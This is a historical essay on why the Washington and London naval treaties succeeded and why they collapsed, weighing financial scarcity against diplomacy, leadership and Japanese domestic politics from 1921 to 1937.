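At the same meeting Katō said that news of fortifications on American islands always caused alarm in Japan. He said it would help him if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would leave Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima as they were. He warned that even then he would have considerable difficulty accepting 60 percent.

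According to the minutes that Pell quotes, Hughes at first resisted. He said the American people would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own possessions. He suggested, as a personal idea, a looser arrangement in which either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, but the other could then end the whole naval agreement and build ships again. When Katō held to a freeze, Hughes said he could consider it only if Japan accepted the naval proposal and joined the Four-Power Treaty, in which the United States, Britain, France and Japan agreed to respect one another's Pacific possessions. That treaty also replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan.

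Tokyo accepted this linkage. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported in December that the foreign minister, Uchida, was prepared to yield on the ratio as part of a general settlement that included fortifications. Uchida had told the Privy Council, the emperor's advisory body, that the government had taken the question away from the naval experts.

The details took longer to settle, and Press Association's *Arms Conference* reported only on 30 January 1922, a week before the signing, that Japan had replied about the islands and generally approved the plan. The freeze on fortifications no longer covered Hawaii. This was a significant gain for the United States, since Hawaii could now become the main base for any fleet crossing the Pacific.

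### Which terms scarcity explains

Shortage of money explains well why all three navies agreed to stop building, and it also fits their choice of which ships to keep. Maurer points out that modern theories of arms control predict that governments will scrap old weapons and protect new ones, but in 1922 the three governments kept most of their older battleships and gave up nearly all their latest designs. The old ships were already paid for, while the new ones still needed large sums. To save money, the governments also allowed navies to convert hulls due for scrapping into aircraft carriers.

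France's position shows the effect of scarcity most plainly. The French delegation wanted a battle fleet equal to Japan's and larger than Italy's. But France had no large warship programme to give up in return, and catching up with Japan would have been prohibitively expensive, so the government accepted 175,000 tons and a parity with Italy that the delegation resented. France could afford to compete in smaller warships, and it successfully refused any limit on cruisers and submarines.

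Financial pressure had not been enough to produce an agreement earlier. Britain was already deep in debt in 1919, when Lloyd George sought a naval agreement with the United States at the Paris Peace Conference. He threatened to withhold British support for the League of Nations, but the talks failed because the two governments could not agree on the relative size of their fleets. Lord Grey's mission to Washington later that year also failed. By 1921 the slump had made restraint more urgent, and opposition in Congress to the building programme had grown. Britain had also stopped asking for superiority in battleships, and Hughes offered to give up more new ships than any other country.

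Scarcity explains the ratio less well. It explains why Japan could not expect to outbuild the United States, but not why its share was 60 percent instead of 70. The disputed ten points came to 52,500 tons of the American cap of 525,000, or one and a half battleships of the maximum size. Japan had several such ships under construction and could surely have found the money for one or two more over the following decade.

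The Japanese government's reasons were partly diplomatic. According to Warren, Uchida told the Privy Council that the Americans, British and French would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. Warren's account of the meeting does not mention the cost of the fleet. *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from the Japanese official archive JACAR, says that Katō weighed both the financial burden and cooperation with the United States. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online gives the same two reasons and describes the freeze on fortifications as his compensation for the ratio. It seems that money made Katō want an agreement, and that the freeze and the fear of isolation persuaded his government to accept the American figure.

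The United States also scrapped nearly finished ships for reasons that had little to do with money. Of the three battleships closest to completion, the treaty let the navy finish the Colorado and the West Virginia but not the Washington. Finishing the Washington would have cost far less than starting a new ship, and the United States could easily have paid for it, but one more battleship would have upset the balance that Hughes had just negotiated with Britain and Japan.

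The freeze on fortifications is a mixed case, but for the United States it was close to a limit set above what the country would have built anyway. Maurer, in The National Interest, writes that Hughes accepted the freeze because he believed, "quite rightly", that Congress would not pay in peacetime for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. Later evidence supports that belief. In the 1936 conversation that Pell recorded, Admiral William Standley said that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and General Stanley Embick said that the army considered the islands indefensible.

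Congress was reluctant to pay for the bases, but Katō evidently thought it might change its mind, which would explain why Japan wanted the freeze so badly. Article XIX turned a spending decision that any Congress could reverse into an obligation lasting until at least the end of 1936. The United States could end it only by giving two years' notice and releasing Japan from its limits. Maurer concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific at the start of any war, which is a large gain from a promise that required the Americans to give up little.

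Some Americans saw the arms limits as the result of a political settlement more than of shortage. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) describes the aim as first improving conditions in the Far East to make war in the Pacific less likely, and only then limiting armaments. This fits how Hughes tied the freeze to the Four-Power Treaty. Financial motives may still have mattered, because a government that wants to spend less has good reason to settle its quarrels first.

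### What the powers scrapped and saved

The United States gave up 13 of its 15 unfinished ships. It completed two of the battlecruisers as the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan also converted two of its hulls into carriers. A navy could dispose of the rest by sinking them or breaking them up, and could keep one at a time as a target. It had six months from the treaty's entry into force on 17 August 1923 to make the ships unfit for war by removing their guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and wireless, among other things. It then had another year to finish disposing of them.

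No reliable total exists for the money the treaty saved. The American saving was probably large. The United States had already spent 330 million dollars on the 15 ships, and since most were less than half built, finishing them would probably have cost at least as much again. The money already spent was largely lost, apart from what went into the two carriers. Some of the savings were also temporary, because the navies later spent more on cruisers.

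In Japan the savings were more visible. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who became prime minister after Hara's assassination in November 1921, told the Diet that the conference would allow the government to cut military spending and "have a little surplus for the future". He wanted to spend the money on infrastructure and education. Asada notes that the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and that cuts in personnel caused more discontent than the scrapping of ships. The savings therefore caused political trouble in a navy whose younger officers already felt humiliated by the treaty.

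### If the talks had failed

The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has argued that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics in each country would have prevented heavy spending on battleships anyway. Colin Gray, a critic of arms control, uses the conference to argue, similarly, that arms control works only when nobody really needs it. Maurer (in Goldstein and Maurer) replies that Berkowitz interprets the 1920s through the experience of the Cold War.

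Berkowitz's view has considerable merit. Congress had called for less naval building, the Japanese government had cut the navy's budget estimates as the conference opened, and British newspapers that normally supported the navy were demanding spending cuts, so it is unlikely that all three programmes would have been completed as planned. The Admiralty forecast that by 1928 the United States would have 24 modern capital ships, Japan would have its whole eight-eight fleet and Britain would have 13 ships designed since the Battle of Jutland in 1916. But the Admiralty was trying to win money for new ships, so its forecast is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction.

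The leaders did not act as if the outcome were certain. Lloyd George refused to go to Washington, although Churchill urged him to and the British ambassador argued that his presence for a few days might decide the result. His secretary and mistress, Frances Stevenson, wrote in her diary that he "loathes the idea". Maurer infers from this refusal that he expected the talks to fail, since he would otherwise have wanted the credit. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because Lloyd George was also in the middle of critical negotiations over Ireland.

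Harding's readiness to enter a naval arms race if the talks failed is the strongest evidence against Berkowitz. He might not have persuaded Congress, but the British and Japanese governments had to plan for the possibility that he would. A race could therefore have started even if none of the three governments wanted it or could comfortably pay for it.

Without a treaty, each navy would probably have built fewer ships than it had planned but more than the treaty allowed. The United States would very likely have finished the Washington, Japan would have had strong reasons to complete the Tosa and Kaga, and Britain had already ordered four ships. Each completed ship would have given the other two admiralties a new argument for more funding. Scarcity alone could not prevent this, because a government that cut its own programme had no assurance that the others would follow, as Britain had found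 after the war.

The British historian Corelli Barnett calls the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". He argues that Britain should have built more ships and renewed its alliance with Japan as a counterweight to the United States. That would have meant paying for a large new battle fleet while still in debt to the Americans. Lloyd George's government was already trying to cut naval spending, so it probably would not have kept up such a policy for long.

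## Did hard times make later disarmament conferences succeed?

The results of later disarmament conferences do not fit the idea that scarcity makes limits easier to agree on. The American, British and Japanese governments tried again to limit their navies at Geneva in 1927, in a prosperous decade, and failed. Their 1930 conference in London produced a treaty six months after the Wall Street crash. But the general disarmament conference that about sixty governments opened at Geneva in February 1932 failed during the worst of the Depression, when, on that theory, agreement should have been easiest.

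### The race moves to cruisers

The 1922 treaty limited individual cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Most earlier cruisers had displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, according to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), and British and American ones had usually carried 6-inch guns. The British, American and Japanese navies now designed ships to the new maximum. The Americans wanted large cruisers partly for their fuel capacity, since they had few bases in the Pacific. Costlow notes that the Japanese navy saw its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

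Shortage of money did not reliably slow this competition. In October 1923 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, announced several new cruisers partly to relieve unemployment, and named hard-hit yards that might build them. Japan had to rebuild Tokyo and Yokohama after the 1923 earthquake, and its finance minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, cut 50 million yen from the navy's 1925 estimates, but he did not cut the cruiser programme. The United States, the richest of the three, was slow to build any cruisers. Congress authorised eight 10,000-ton cruisers in 1924 but at first paid for only two, according to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute.

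### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge proposed a conference in February 1927 to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined, and the United States, Britain and Japan met from 20 June to 4 August. The American economy had grown strongly since 1922, though growth paused in 1927, and Japan had just been through a banking panic. All three governments wanted to save money. Coolidge was paying down the national debt, and William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, expected the British proposals to save more than £5 million a year on capital ships and cruisers in the 1930s.

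Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, sets out how the Admiralty calculated the number of cruisers each country needed. It allowed five for every three capital ships, which gave the British and American battle fleets 25 each and Japan's 15. To protect trade, it then added 45 for Britain, 22 for the United States and 6 for Japan, based on the length of each country's sea routes and the density of shipping on them. The table compares the results with the cruisers each country had or planned on 1 February 1927.

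| | Built | Under construction | Projected | Admiralty's calculation of need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 48 | 14 | 9 | 70 |
| United States | 32 | 5 | 13 | 47 |
| Japan | 33 | 6 | 4 | 21 |

The Admiralty's scheme thus put Britain's need at one cruiser fewer than the 71 it had built, begun or projected, and Japan's at 12 fewer than it already had. The comparison is rough because many of the ships in the first column were old, but the scheme would hardly have limited Britain.

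The American delegation, led by the diplomat Hugh Gibson, wanted to cap total tonnage instead. It offered Britain and the United States between 250,000 and 300,000 tons of cruisers each, and Japan between 150,000 and 180,000. Under that cap, Britain could have kept only about thirty cruisers of the largest size. When the Americans pressed for a figure, the British asked for 70 cruisers totalling about 600,000 tons. The Americans insisted on equality with Britain, so accepting this figure would have at least doubled their own proposal. At a cabinet meeting on 4 July, British ministers also worried that if the Americans built 70 cruisers, Japan would ask for 50, and the Admiralty would then want more than 70.

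The delegates also handled the talks badly. Baldwin had forbidden Lord Robert Cecil, one of the British delegates, to tell the Americans beforehand what Britain would propose, because the Admiralty hoped to surprise them. Just before the conference, the American admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" if they refused the 10:10:6 ratio. According to TIME's *Cruiser Crux*, Gibson tested the British claim that their needs were absolute by offering to meet most of their demand for smaller cruisers if the United States could have a slight lead in 10,000-ton ships. Bridgeman answered that Britain would match those ship for ship, so British needs evidently depended partly on what the Americans had. Cecil resigned from the government in protest after the talks collapsed, and Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis, describes Anglo-American relations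 as reaching a nadir.

Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, was less troubled. He mocked the quarrel over "silly little cruisers" and argued that reason and each country's economic circumstances limited navies, so treaties were welcome but unnecessary. In a memorandum to the cabinet, he conceded that the United States could afford to overtake Britain in cruisers, but he expected American taxpayers to object to the cost. He also thought Britain could manage with fewer than 70 cruisers, and that building fewer would calm the Americans.

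Britain did cut back without a treaty. Hansard (1927) shows that by November the government had decided not to lay down two of the cruisers planned for that year. But in the United States, Coolidge asked for the cruisers he would have wanted if the conference had never met, TIME reported, and in February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more. Ronald Campbell, a Foreign Office official, had foreseen this before the talks began, writing that if they failed the American "case for building is unassailable". Churchill was therefore right about Britain, which was short of money. Economic circumstances did not limit the United States in the same way, and the failure at Geneva helped persuade Congress to spend.

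### London, 1930

All three countries had new leaders when the next conference opened in London on 21 January 1930. Herbert Hoover was president, Ramsay MacDonald led a Labour government in Britain, and Hamaguchi, the former finance minister, was prime minister of Japan. According to Dingman, the stock market crash of October 1929 made naval limits look like the easiest way to cut government spending, and most leaders then believed such cuts would restore prosperity.

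This is probably a fair account of the mood in London, but the crash came too late to explain why the conference met. MacDonald visited Hoover early in October 1929, and Britain sent out the invitations on 7 October, more than two weeks before the crash. By then MacDonald had largely settled the quarrel that wrecked the 1927 talks, by accepting 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons in place of the Admiralty's 70. The two governments still disagreed about how many heavy cruisers, those with 8-inch guns, the United States could have.

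The treaty divided cruisers into two classes by gun size. Ramold (2022), in *London Naval Treaty*, explains that the Americans wanted heavily armed ships to scout for their battle fleet, while the British wanted many lighter ones to police the empire. The totals below come from the treaty text on NavWeaps, with Japan's shares added.

| | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US |
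|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The British total was larger, but the United States could replace any of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers per ship. If it replaced all three, it would have 338,998 tons of cruisers, two tons short of the British total. The negotiators thus let the Americans choose between more heavy cruisers and a total almost equal to Britain's.

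The effect of financial pressure is clearest in the clauses on battleships. The three largest navies had been due to start replacing their old battleships in 1931, and the treaty postponed this until after 1936. They also agreed to dispose of nine ships, five British, three American and one Japanese, though each country could keep one for training. The delay in replacements saved all three a great deal of money without reopening the argument over ratios.

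### A cap written around a building schedule

According to Hattori's *Japan at War and Peace* (2021), the Japanese cabinet had set three aims in November 1929: 70 percent of the American total in auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines), 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and no reduction in its submarine force. The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador to London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, worked out a compromise that left Japan only 1,290 tons short of the 368,340 tons needed to meet the first aim, a gap smaller than one large destroyer. Japan also won equality in submarines, though with a smaller force than it wanted.

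Heavy cruisers were harder, because Japan's 108,400 tons fell 17,600 tons short of 70 percent of the American cap. Reed and Matsudaira dealt with this by slowing the American programme. The United States planned to complete fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935, and the treaty barred it from completing the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. At 10,000 tons a ship, Japan's tonnage would equal about 72 percent of the American total when the United States had fifteen ships, 68 percent at sixteen, 64 percent at seventeen and 60 percent at eighteen.

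| Year | Most American heavy cruisers | Tons | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 150,000 | 72.3% |
| 1936 | 16 | 160,000 | 67.8% |
| 1937 | 17 | 170,000 | 63.8% |
| 1938 | 18 | 180,000 | 60.2% |

The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, after a new conference in 1935. Japan's share would therefore stay at or above about 68 percent while the treaty lasted, and its delegates could enter that conference with more than 72 percent. The 60 percent ratio that angered the Japanese navy would apply only if a later agreement preserved it, or if the Americans kept building to the same schedule and Japan added nothing.

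Under the schedule, the United States could build heavy cruisers for years before reaching its cap, because it had only two in service when the delegates signed. Japan's twelve, including those under construction, already filled its allowance. Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference*, a museum's account, also notes that some limits were higher than what the powers then had. The heavy cruiser cap therefore constrained the poorer country first, the reverse of what one would expect if Japan had signed because it could not build any more.

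The treaty did change some plans. According to a British cable of April 1930 on Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, the First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that the Americans had arrived at the conference planning 23 heavy cruisers. Britain dropped three planned ships, and Japan gave up others it had expected to build. But the American ships were largely authorised by Congress and not yet paid for, so the reduction from 23 to a maximum of 18 is weaker evidence of restraint than the Japanese halt.

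A halt could also damage Japan's ability to build later, so the treaty let Japan start replacing some destroyers and submarines early to give its yards work during the halt.

### The ratification fight in Tokyo

Hamaguchi's party had won a general election in February 1930, and he wanted the treaty for diplomatic and financial reasons. He argued that failure in London would threaten international stability and start an arms race that Japan could not win. The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, added to the pressure by hinting that the United States and Britain would sign without Japan.

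Katō Kanji, the admiral who had opposed the 1922 ratio, was now chief of the Naval General Staff. He insisted on a full 70 percent ratio in heavy cruisers, and his deputy leaked the compromise figures and the navy's objections to the Tokyo newspapers. Katō also asked for an audience with the emperor, but a court official delayed it until 2 April, the day after the emperor approved the cabinet's instructions to accept the compromise. In Dingman's account, the emperor's wish for a treaty forced Katō to give way. Hattori thinks that by 2 April Katō wanted only to have his concerns heard. That may be true of the audience, but he resigned in June and kept working against the treaty's supporters in the navy.

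The delegates signed on 22 April, and the dispute then became constitutional. Article 11 of the Japanese constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces, and Article 12 let him decide their organisation on the cabinet's advice. The constitution did not make clear which article covered the size of the fleet. The opposition party, the Seiyūkai, which had just lost an election, used Katō's protest to accuse the cabinet of interfering with the supreme command. The accusation was politically convenient, but it also undermined the right of any elected cabinet to overrule the admirals on naval limits.

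Hamaguchi eventually won the Privy Council's approval, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October. Six weeks later a gunman shot him at Tokyo Station, and he died of his wounds the following year. His government had a good reason to sign because it was short of money, but that mattered much less to officers who judged the treaty by whether Japan could win a battle.

### The World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34

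The general conference covered armies and air forces as well as navies. The League of Nations (1930) had prepared a draft convention with tables for the maximum number of troops each country could keep at home, overseas and in total. The draft left the numbers for governments to fill in, and the German delegation had already attached reservations to it.

The 1919 peace treaty allowed Germany only 100,000 soldiers and no tanks or military aircraft, and it described these limits as preparation for general disarmament. German governments argued that the other powers therefore had to cut their forces towards Germany's level or let Germany build up towards theirs. France feared either outcome because Germany, with more people and heavy industry, could expand an equal army faster in a war. Britain and the United States had promised France a security guarantee in 1919, but it lapsed when the American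 Senate rejected the peace settlement, and French governments wanted a replacement before they made cuts.

France's opening plan in February 1932 would have placed the most powerful weapons, including heavy bombers, at the disposal of the League and given it an international force. In June Hoover proposed abolishing tanks, bombers and large mobile guns, and cutting by a third the part of each army not needed to keep order at home. He presented the plan partly as a way to save money. France objected that it offered no new protection, and Britain disliked its naval cuts.

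Germany then stayed away until December, when the other main powers accepted its claim to equal rights within a system that would give every country security. Both sides could accept this wording only because it left open whether equality or security had to come first. In March 1933 MacDonald proposed 200,000 troops each in Europe for France, Germany, Italy and Poland, which would have doubled the German army and shrunk the French. Adolf Hitler had become chancellor in January, and in October he withdrew Germany from both the conference and the League after the other powers proposed a trial period before Germany could have the weapons they kept. The conference faded out in 1934 without a convention.

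Germany had about six million unemployed when the World Disarmament Conference opened in 1932, and most of the governments represented there were cutting their budgets. Yet France had begun spending nearly three billion francs on fortifications along its eastern border because it did not trust an agreement to protect it. Fanning writes that more and more countries lost interest in disarmament as the Depression deepened, the opposite of what we would expect if scarcity alone led countries to disarm.

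### How much the economy explains

Three conferences are too few to isolate the effect of the economy, especially since so much else changed between them. The comparison between 1927 and 1930 is the most useful, because the same three powers were bargaining over the same ships and already wanted savings in 1927. The main change was that Britain, under a different government, gave up its claim to 70 cruisers. It did so before the crash, so the concession did not depend on the slump, though the slump probably made it easier to defend the treaty at home and to postpone new battleships.

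Dingman attributes much of the difference to leadership. Coolidge and Baldwin had kept their distance from the 1927 talks, but in 1930 MacDonald led his own delegation and Hoover sent his secretary of state. This explanation is persuasive for the naval conferences, but it does not explain the later failure, since Hoover and MacDonald each proposed a plan for general disarmament. Their prestige was not enough to settle the disagreement between France and Germany over whether Germany should remain weaker at all.

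The type of weapon mattered too. A government could count another navy's cruisers and see new ones coming years ahead, and it saved a lot of money by not building its own. Armies were harder to compare because their strength depended on trained reservists and factories as well as serving soldiers. A government that discharged troops in 1932 also sent them into a labour market with few jobs.

The Depression may have given governments a stronger motive to save money on arms, but it also helped bring Hitler to power, and he had no intention of accepting the limits. The Nazi party won under 3 percent of the German vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, and mass unemployment was a large part of the reason.

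## Why did the naval limits collapse in the 1930s?

The naval caps outlasted the general disarmament conference, but only until the end of 1936. Japan ended them by giving notice in December 1934, when its economy was growing quickly and its navy was spending more on equipment than in any year since 1921. This seems to fit the idea that governments accept limits when they are poor and drop them when money returns. But by then, officers who opposed the treaties had also taken control of the Japanese navy, and the United States had begun building ships the treaties had long allowed it.

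### From Manchuria to the walkout

In September 1931 Japanese army officers began to seize Manchuria, in north-east China, without their government's approval. O'Neil writes that they had convinced themselves Japan's security depended on the region and its resources were a key to Japan's prosperity. The League of Nations condemned the takeover, and early in 1933 Japan decided to leave the League. In a telegram from Geneva, *The Acting Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary*, Gibson and Wilson reported that the Japanese delegates disagreed sharply over whether to leave the disarmament conference as well. The army officers wanted to go, but the diplomats and naval officers wanted to stay, so some of the navy's representatives evidently still saw a use in negotiating.

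Japan, Britain and the United States held preliminary naval talks in London in late 1934. Japan proposed replacing the 5:5:3 ratio with a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for all navies. It also wanted to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as tightly as possible. The Americans and British refused. According to Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan then asked all the powers to join it in giving notice to end the Washington treaty, presumably to avoid the blame. None agreed, so Japan gave notice alone. Saito assured the Americans that his government had no intention of "naval aggrandisement".

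When the second London conference opened in December 1935, the Japanese delegates said they hoped for a common ceiling low enough to require substantial cuts in their own fleet. Even a ceiling at Japan's current number of battleships would have forced the Americans and British to scrap two-fifths of theirs, while a ceiling at the American level would have let Japan build two-thirds more. A low ceiling would have given Japan equality at very little cost, so Japan could demand parity without being rich enough to build up to the American level.

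Davis set out the American reply in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He argued that a navy's ability to defend its country also depends on its distance from other powers, the length of its sea routes and the position of its outlying possessions. With equal fleets, he said, Japan would therefore have far more than it needed to defend its own waters. He offered a proportional cut in all the fleets, which would have preserved the ratio that Japan wanted to abolish. The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. Roger Dingman's U.S. Naval Institute article notes that Americans took the news calmly. The Washington Post found "no cause for excitement", and the Los Angeles Times welcomed a naval race.

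### Limits on size, and a way out of them

The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Treaty two months later. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships but cut their largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14. According to the text on NavWeaps, the treaty also lowered the normal limit on aircraft carriers from 27,000 tons to 23,000 and, with some exceptions, barred new heavy cruisers until 1943. Each party had to send the others its annual building programme and the details of each ship, and then wait four months before laying the keel.

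With no cap on total tonnage, a government could build as many ships as it could pay for. It saved money because each ship cost less and because it had assurance that a rival's larger design would not suddenly make a new battleship obsolete. The parties planned another conference for 1941, partly to find ways to make battleships cheaper.

The 14-inch gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 treaty had not accepted it by 1 April 1937, and Japan refused. Guns took years to make, so Britain could not wait for that date and built its five King George V-class battleships with 14-inch guns. The United States had designed its new ships to allow for a change of guns, and it switched to 16-inch ones.

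The treaty also had an escalator clause to deal with countries outside it. If one of them authorised or built a ship above the limits, a party could notify the others, consult them for three months and then exceed the limits as far as its security required. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan declined to say. They invoked the clause and in June raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The United States then designed its Iowa-class battleships to the new limit, which suggests that the old one had constrained its designs.

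### Did money become easier for Japan?

Japan returned to the gold standard in January 1930, fixing the yen at its pre-war value of almost 50 American cents. To hold that rate, the government had to keep spending and prices down just as the Depression began. The price of raw silk, one of Japan's main exports, fell in New York from about $5 a pound in 1929 to about $1.25 in 1932.

Takahashi Korekiyo, prime minister when Japan signed the Washington treaty, became finance minister in December 1931 and took Japan off the gold standard on his first day in office, according to Iwata (2013), in *Remarks at a symposium in honor of Korekiyo Takahashi*. He cut interest rates, borrowed, and let the yen fall to little more than 20 cents at its lowest. Central government spending rose by about half between 1931 and 1933.

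On 25 November 1932 the Bank of Japan began to buy new government bonds directly from the government. *Policy Debates on Public Finance*, a study of the archives, finds that the bank's officials were confident they could control the money supply by selling the bonds on to private buyers, contrary to the older view that Takahashi forced the policy on the bank. The purchases let the government borrow without first finding private lenders, which greatly loosened the fiscal constraint on the armed forces.

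The table below shows how much of the new money went to naval equipment and aircraft. The spending figures come from O'Neil's tables, and the last two columns are ratios calculated from his spending and national product figures.

| Year | Naval equipment and aircraft (millions of yen, current prices) | The same in 1934–36 prices | Share of Japan's national product | US national product as a multiple of Japan's |
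|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 314 | 339 | 2.9% | 11.3 |
| 1924 | 132 | 127 | 1.0% | 13.4 |
| 1931 | 113 | 160 | 1.2% | 13.0 |
| 1934 | 269 | 275 | 1.6% | 9.1 |
| 1936 | 321 | 312 | 1.6% | 10.3 |
| 1937 | 526 | 353 | 1.8% | 10.5 |

The Japanese navy's equipment spending rose by about 70 percent in real terms between 1931 and 1934, which supports the view that easier money came before Japan's exit from the treaties. But the whole increase came while the treaties were in force, and in 1936 the navy was still spending slightly less in real terms than in 1921, although the economy was much larger.

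Japan's spending on naval equipment jumped in 1937, the first year without caps, mostly because prices rose. Real spending grew by only 13 percent. The army, which went to war with China that July, raised its spending on equipment and aircraft from 95 million yen to 972 million. Large warships take years to build, so the first year's figures understate what the navy planned. Still, they give no sign that the caps had been holding back a large sum the navy was ready to spend immediately.

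Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that the army and navy would take about 47 percent of Japan's next budget, almost the same share as in 1921. He expected the national debt to reach 9.9 billion yen in 1936, compared with a national income of 10.6 billion yen in 1930, the latest official estimate. With heavy taxes, a costly occupation of Manchuria and many people in need of relief, he could not see how Japan could afford a fleet equal to the American or British one. He therefore guessed that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race" and would offer a compromise before the treaty expired. His figures were sound, but his prediction failed because Japan's decision-makers gave the figures less weight than he did.

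By 1935 even Takahashi, the finance minister, was trying to restrain the military. He judged that the economy had recovered and, against the military's wishes, began to tighten spending and tried to stop the bank's bond purchases. He was still trying to limit the military's budget when the Japanese delegation walked out of the London talks in January 1936. Young army officers murdered him six weeks later, on 26 February.

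Economists disagree about what caused Japan's recovery. In *Exchange Rate Adjustment, Monetary Policy and Fiscal Stimulus*, Shibamoto and Shizume (2014) fitted a statistical model to monthly data from 1920 to 1936, using commodity futures prices to estimate expected inflation. They found that the fall of the yen had the strongest effect and that fiscal policy had a limited one. An earlier study by Myung Soo Cha, using a similar method, had found that fiscal expansion mattered most. If Shibamoto and Shizume are right, Japan did not need to build warships to recover, though the recovery made it easier to pay for them.

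### Warships as public works

The faith in spending cuts that had helped the 1930 treaty did not last. Dingman writes that by the mid-1930s deficit spending, even on warships, appeared to restart growth, which mattered more to politicians' survival in office than limiting navies did.

The change is clearest in the United States, where Hoover had responded to the slump by limiting ships. Soon after taking office in March 1933, his successor, Franklin D. Roosevelt, responded to it by assigning nearly a quarter of a billion dollars to warships from money that Congress had voted for public works. A year later Congress approved more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft, to be built over eight years.

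None of this broke a treaty, because the United States was well below its limits. But it made the treaties less valuable to Japan. While the Americans built little, the Japanese navy was much stronger relative to the American fleet than the agreed ratios implied. Grew believed that Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the Americans would never build up to their caps. Two administrations, a strong peace movement and the Depression had all encouraged that assumption.

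Grew thought that actual American ships would make Japan compromise. Japan gave notice nine months after Congress approved the programme, which suggests that the programme may have hastened its departure instead. *Naval Policy*, a newspaper cable from January 1936, quotes a Japanese spokesman as saying that Japan did not want to match British and American building, but that American building up to the treaty limits "causes uneasiness in Japan". The programme can't be called the cause of the exit, because Katō Kanji and his supporters had opposed the ratios since 1922, but it did give them a better argument. A cap can suit a poorer country well while a richer one stays below it, but the poorer country may lose interest when the richer one starts building up to it.

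Britain had less reason to fear the end of the system than it had in 1921. According to Dingman, it relied on its base at Singapore and on separate naval agreements with European countries, and it hoped for closer cooperation with the Americans. Neither Roosevelt nor Baldwin staked much prestige on the 1935 conference. Roosevelt sent the navy's senior officer and a diplomat, whereas Hoover had sent two cabinet members.

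### The treaties' opponents take over the navy

Historians call the officers around Katō Kanji the Fleet Faction and their opponents the Treaty Faction. The Treaty Faction held to the late Katō Tomosaburō's view that Japan could not win a shipbuilding race. It won the 1930 ratification fight, but the Fleet Faction then gradually drove its opponents out of influential posts.

Political violence in Japan helped end the naval limits. In May 1932 young naval officers helped murder the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and governments led by political parties ended with him. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, removed many senior officers who favoured the treaties. *The Decline of Joyakuha in the Beginning Years of Showa*, a Japanese study of this purge, traces it to its last case, the forced retirement of Vice Admiral Hori Teikichi, whom colleagues considered one of the ablest men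 in the navy. The general staff, where the Fleet Faction was strong, also took power from the navy ministry, which had negotiated the earlier limits.

Okada Keisuke, the prime minister who gave notice in 1934, was a retired admiral who had helped to win acceptance of the 1930 treaty. That he gave notice anyway shows how little room remained for a moderate leader. Grew reported rumours, which he could not confirm, that young officers and cadets had planned in November 1934 to assassinate members of the government. The murder of Inukai had already shown ministers that such plans could succeed.

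Dingman attributes the politicians' silence to a "fearsome, barely averted military coup". If he means the uprising in which Takahashi died, it came too late to explain either the notice or the walkout. The earlier killings and plots are a better explanation. Dingman also reports that the Fleet Faction ignored warnings from diplomats, and even from some generals, that it was foolish to provoke other countries into an arms race. Those warnings resemble the argument that had prevailed in 1922 and 1930, but the people who now decided naval policy no longer accepted it.

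### Parity, giant battleships and oil

Years of bargaining over ratios had made them a public measure of a country's rank. Japan had sought 70 percent of American strength at Washington and again in London in 1930, and by 1934 it wanted parity. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, noticed that the Japanese press said the country could not defend itself with less than parity while boasting that its navy could easily defeat the American one. These claims could hardly both be true, so the demand probably had as much to do with status as with defence. Finances do not explain it well, because Japan's economy was still far smaller than America's.

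Some Japanese officers also saw a way to compete without matching American numbers. O'Neil (2003), in *Military Transformation as a Competitive Systemic Process*, writes that the Japanese navy had concluded from its war with Russia in 1904–05 that its equipment must be superior in quality if not in quantity. In 1934 the Naval General Staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns, which could outrange anything in the American fleet. Japan began building the resulting Yamato-class ships, of about 64,000 tons each, in November 1937. American designers were reluctant to match them because ships that large would have been too broad for the Panama Canal.

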